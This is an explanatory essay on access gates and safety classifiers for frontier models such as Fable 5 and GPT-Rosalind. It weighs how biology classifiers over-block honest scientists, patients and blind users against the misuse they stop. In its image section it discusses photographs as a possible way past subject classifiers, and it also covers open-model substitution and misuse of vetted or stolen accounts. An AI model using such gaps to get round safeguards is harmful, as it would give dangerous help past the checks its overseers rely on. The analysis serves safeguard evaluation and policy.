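
### What honest users lose

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it thought refining the classifier first would delay the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology. At launch, the safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

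That average doesn't measure how much the classifier disrupted the people it affected. If 3 in every 100 sessions concern biology and the classifier interrupts all of those and no others, the average is only 3%, but a biologist is interrupted in every session about their work. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that rerouting such questions drew a swift backlash from AI researchers.

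In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that define what it should block. The company described harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, created new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. This cut biology-related fallbacks by 85% in Anthropic's tests. Patients asking about symptoms gained most, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work.

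Anthropic has since described the improvement more narrowly. In September, it wrote that the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, a category that leaves out the questions a professional would ask. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no figure for the harmful requests the classifier misses. A classifier that blocks less may also miss more, so outsiders need that figure as well as the 85%.

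Professional virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic uses captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, to show why the boundary is difficult to draw. Scientists developed the drug by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, so a classifier that stops people from studying toxins would also have stopped that work.

The restrictions affected scientists, a group Anthropic was trying to attract. On 27 August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted places to researchers around the world, but those in biology and chemistry could use only its Opus-class models. Anthropic's later test scores give a rough idea of what they lost. On a test of long scientific computing tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards, scored 75.3%. The gap between Fable and Mythos is small either because few of the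 tasks trigger the safeguards or because the fallback handles them well. A researcher who works entirely in a blocked subject would lose far more than these averages suggest.

Other teams may also be unable to reproduce research that continues to use Fable if a fallback changes the model halfway through an analysis. IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and any fallback, and to repeat analyses that important decisions depend on.

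Gating still disadvantages people who can't easily apply for trusted access. An amateur scientist has no organisation to verify, for example, and OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories covers only universities in the United States. These users may be as honest as an approved company's staff, but checking them individually would be slow and expensive.

### Do the gates cover pictures?

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access by subject, not by type of input. The classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). *Behold Mythos!* lists images among the inputs that Fable 5 accepts, and Anthropic promotes the model's ability to read precise numbers from scientific figures. OpenAI's setup instructions for GPT-Rosalind cover permissions for models, research skills and coding tools, but none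 for images.

A gate that restricts access by subject covers photographs only if its classifiers can recognise the subject in them. In its launch announcement for Fable 5 and its explanation of the biology safeguards, Anthropic doesn't say whether its classifiers can do this. They probably can to some extent if they use the model's activations, as some of OpenAI's do. But if they recognise subjects less reliably in photographs than in typed questions, image input weakens the gate for every blocked subject.

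Because Fable tells users about fallbacks, outside testers could send it questions from a biology textbook, each as text and as a photograph of the page, and compare how often it falls back. If the true rates were 30% for text and 20% for photographs, about 290 questions in each form would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The testers would need fewer if they analysed the two forms of each question as a pair. The test would measure only how the classifiers treat harmless questions, so Anthropic would still have to run the equivalent test on dangerous ones.

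Gates that cover only biology and hacking also miss some of the harms for which images matter most. Fable's new classifiers don't cover requests to work out where someone took a photograph, so any protection against a stalker has to come from the model's training and the company's other rules.

### What would a gate on image upload cost?

A company could instead let everyone type but require verification before anyone sends a picture. This would prevent unverified users from using image attacks or getting help that depends on a photograph, but it would not affect typed questions about dangerous subjects.

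| Request | Gate on biology | Gate on image upload |
|---|---|---|
| A typed question about a virology method | Blocked | Allowed |
| A photograph of a failed virology experiment | Blocked if the classifier recognises it | Blocked |
| A blind user's photograph of a medicine label | Allowed, unless the classifier makes a mistake | Blocked |
| A photograph with the question "Where is this?" | Allowed | Blocked |

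Blind users would lose the most. Typing couldn't replace many of the descriptions they request, as in the Be My Eyes trial, because they can't describe a label they can't see. A company could exempt blind people, but they would have to prove a disability to get something other users might do without. Some would give up, especially if verification required a photograph of an identity card.

Restricting access to image input would undo part of the August improvement for patients. Anthropic wants Fable to help people interpret laboratory results, and many people have those results on paper. They could type in the numbers, but a misplaced decimal point could make a normal result look alarming. They would find it even harder to describe a rash or a swollen ankle in words.

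Researchers would have to copy figures by hand or apply for verification, even in subjects such as astronomy where nobody worries about misuse. A historian reading old handwriting or a student with a photograph of a whiteboard would face the same obstacle.

An invented example shows how a classifier could stop most misuse while blocking far fewer requests than turning off image upload. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 pictures a day, 100 of which concern blocked biology topics, and misusers sent ten of those 100. Turning off image upload would stop all 100,000 requests. A classifier that recognises 90% of the biology pictures and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would stop about 1,090 requests, almost 99% fewer, including nine of the ten from misusers.

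If the classifier recognised only 10% of the biology pictures, it would catch one misuser in ten, and the case for restricting images would be stronger. Even then, a company could limit the restriction to conversations that already seem to concern a blocked subject. If it restricted all image uploads, a misuser could switch to a competitor that didn't, or run an open model that reads images. For dual-use knowledge, restricting image uploads would therefore have large drawbacks and probably prevent little misuse.

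### Whom do gates stop when open models exist?

When access is gated, a misuser loses the difference in value between the hosted model's answer and the best answer they can still get. In the invented figures used earlier, Fable's answer is worth 1 and the fallback's is worth 0.7. If the best open model's answer is worth 0.6, the misuser uses the fallback and loses 0.3. If a new open model's answer is worth 0.85, the loss drops to 0.15, and if one matches Fable, the misuser loses nothing.

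Gates most reliably stop people who won't look for an alternative, such as someone who asks a dangerous question on impulse. A capable and patient group can run an open model, so a gate limits it only in tasks where hosted models are better. Access to those better models could still be valuable to a state weapons programme. Anthropic cites such well-resourced actors as a reason for its broad restrictions on biology, and refers to a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes.

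Professionals with legitimate questions also have good reason to switch to open models. Triggering a fallback ten times a day can delay a biologist who has a deadline to meet. Open models may also answer questions that a hosted model refuses, as the researcher with the laboratory question found. Nobody appears to have published a count of users who have switched for this reason, so the size of the effect is unknown.

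When misusers move from a gated model to an open one, the company hosting the gated model loses the chance to detect them. This may be worthwhile for society if the open model is much weaker, because misusers can do less with it. If the open model is nearly as good, that chance is lost for very little benefit.

A gate is also less useful when the company's other models are nearly as capable. On a protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. Opus 5.5, from the class of models that Anthropic uses for fallbacks, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, higher than Mythos 5.1's 79.1%. At least on this task, a fallback to Opus 5.5 would therefore protect the public mainly through Opus 5.5's own safeguards. Anthropic already restricts advanced hacking help on Opus 5.5 and requires security teams to apply for it.

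### How long does a gate stay useful?

Hosted models have recently led open ones by about three or four months overall, so gating access to one model loses most of its value after about that long. Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is more capable overall, 148 days later, on 4 November. Gating Fable 5 still matters for any biological tasks on which it remains ahead.

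Verification can use up much of this period. Anthropic announced on 27 August, 79 days after Fable 5's launch, that it had enrolled its first life scientists. Most biologists therefore had no access for more than half the time before a better open model appeared. The delay matters less for scientists now in the programme, because they can move to each new version. But those still waiting lose the benefit of the model's lead over open models, and keeping them out provides less protection each month.

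Restricting access temporarily can still do lasting good if defenders use the time. Security teams that had Mythos Preview in April could find and repair flaws before the public got a model of the same class in June, and those repairs remain in place after attackers get an equally good model. A few months' delay probably achieves less in biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

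Companies can also try to make the lead last longer. Anthropic blocks distillation partly because a competitor could use Fable's answers to build a nearly equal model and release it without safeguards. It tightened these defences with Fable 5.1. If they work, gated access to biology and hacking capabilities will stay effective for longer. The defences also protect Anthropic's business, so the company would have a reason to build them even if they did nothing for safety.

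RAND, a research organisation, has proposed restricting some of the material that anyone could use to build a dangerous model. Its nine measures, described in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), include protecting certain biological tools and data. The proposal's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that tiered access could let legitimate scientists use the datasets most open to misuse. Developers of open models would also lack that data, so the restriction might still work after competitors catch up with a leading company. But restricting data now wouldn't remove copies already in circulation, and Owens notes that limiting public access could slow science.

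### What if the misuser has a vetted account?

A trusted access programme reduces the number of people who can use a dangerous capability but gives each of them much more of it. If the model has been trained not to refuse biology questions, a dishonest vetted employee or an outsider with a stolen password could misuse it without a jailbreak.

Suppose 1,000 members of the public each ask a public assistant one blocked question, and 5% get an answer. Fifty people then have one answer each. Now suppose a programme admits 10,000 professionals, two of whom are misusers. If each misuser asks 25 questions and gets an answer every time, the two also collect 50 answers, but have 25 each. If a harmful plan needs many answers, the two vetted misusers are more dangerous than the 50 members of the public who got one. They may also have a laboratory and the skill to use it.

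Vetted accounts may lead to less harm than public ones. A trained virologist already knows much of what the model could explain and has colleagues to ask, so the model may help them less than it would help a novice. The company also knows which organisation an account belongs to, which should deter people who would feel safe misusing an anonymous account. OpenAI's requirement that each organisation choose its users individually makes it easier to trace misuse to a person.

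Privacy rules can weaken this protection. Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which business customers store their own data while automated monitoring checks it for misuse. By default, the customer does any human review. This is a reasonable way to catch a dishonest employee at an honest company, but it would leave a dishonest company to review itself. Until the system is ready, some customers in the cybersecurity programme can use Mythos 5.2 under agreements that Anthropic will keep none of their data. Some of the people with the loosest safeguards on hacking may therefore leave Anthropic with fewer records than an ordinary Fable user does.

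GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, found in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) that developers have largely focused their evaluations on standard releases and given less consistent attention to trusted access programmes. It listed evaluating the biological risks from these programmes first among its five priorities. EU law already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce such risks, but gives them considerable discretion over how to do so.

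OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for dangerous capabilities and compared the results with its thresholds for severe harm. These tests measure what the model can do, which is only part of the risk. Evaluating the whole programme would also mean submitting false applications to see how many are approved, and simulating a stolen account to see how soon the company notices. It would require a new kind of uplift trial too, because the trials in virology and laboratory work recruited novices and are a poor guide to what trained biologists could do with a model that rarely refuses them.
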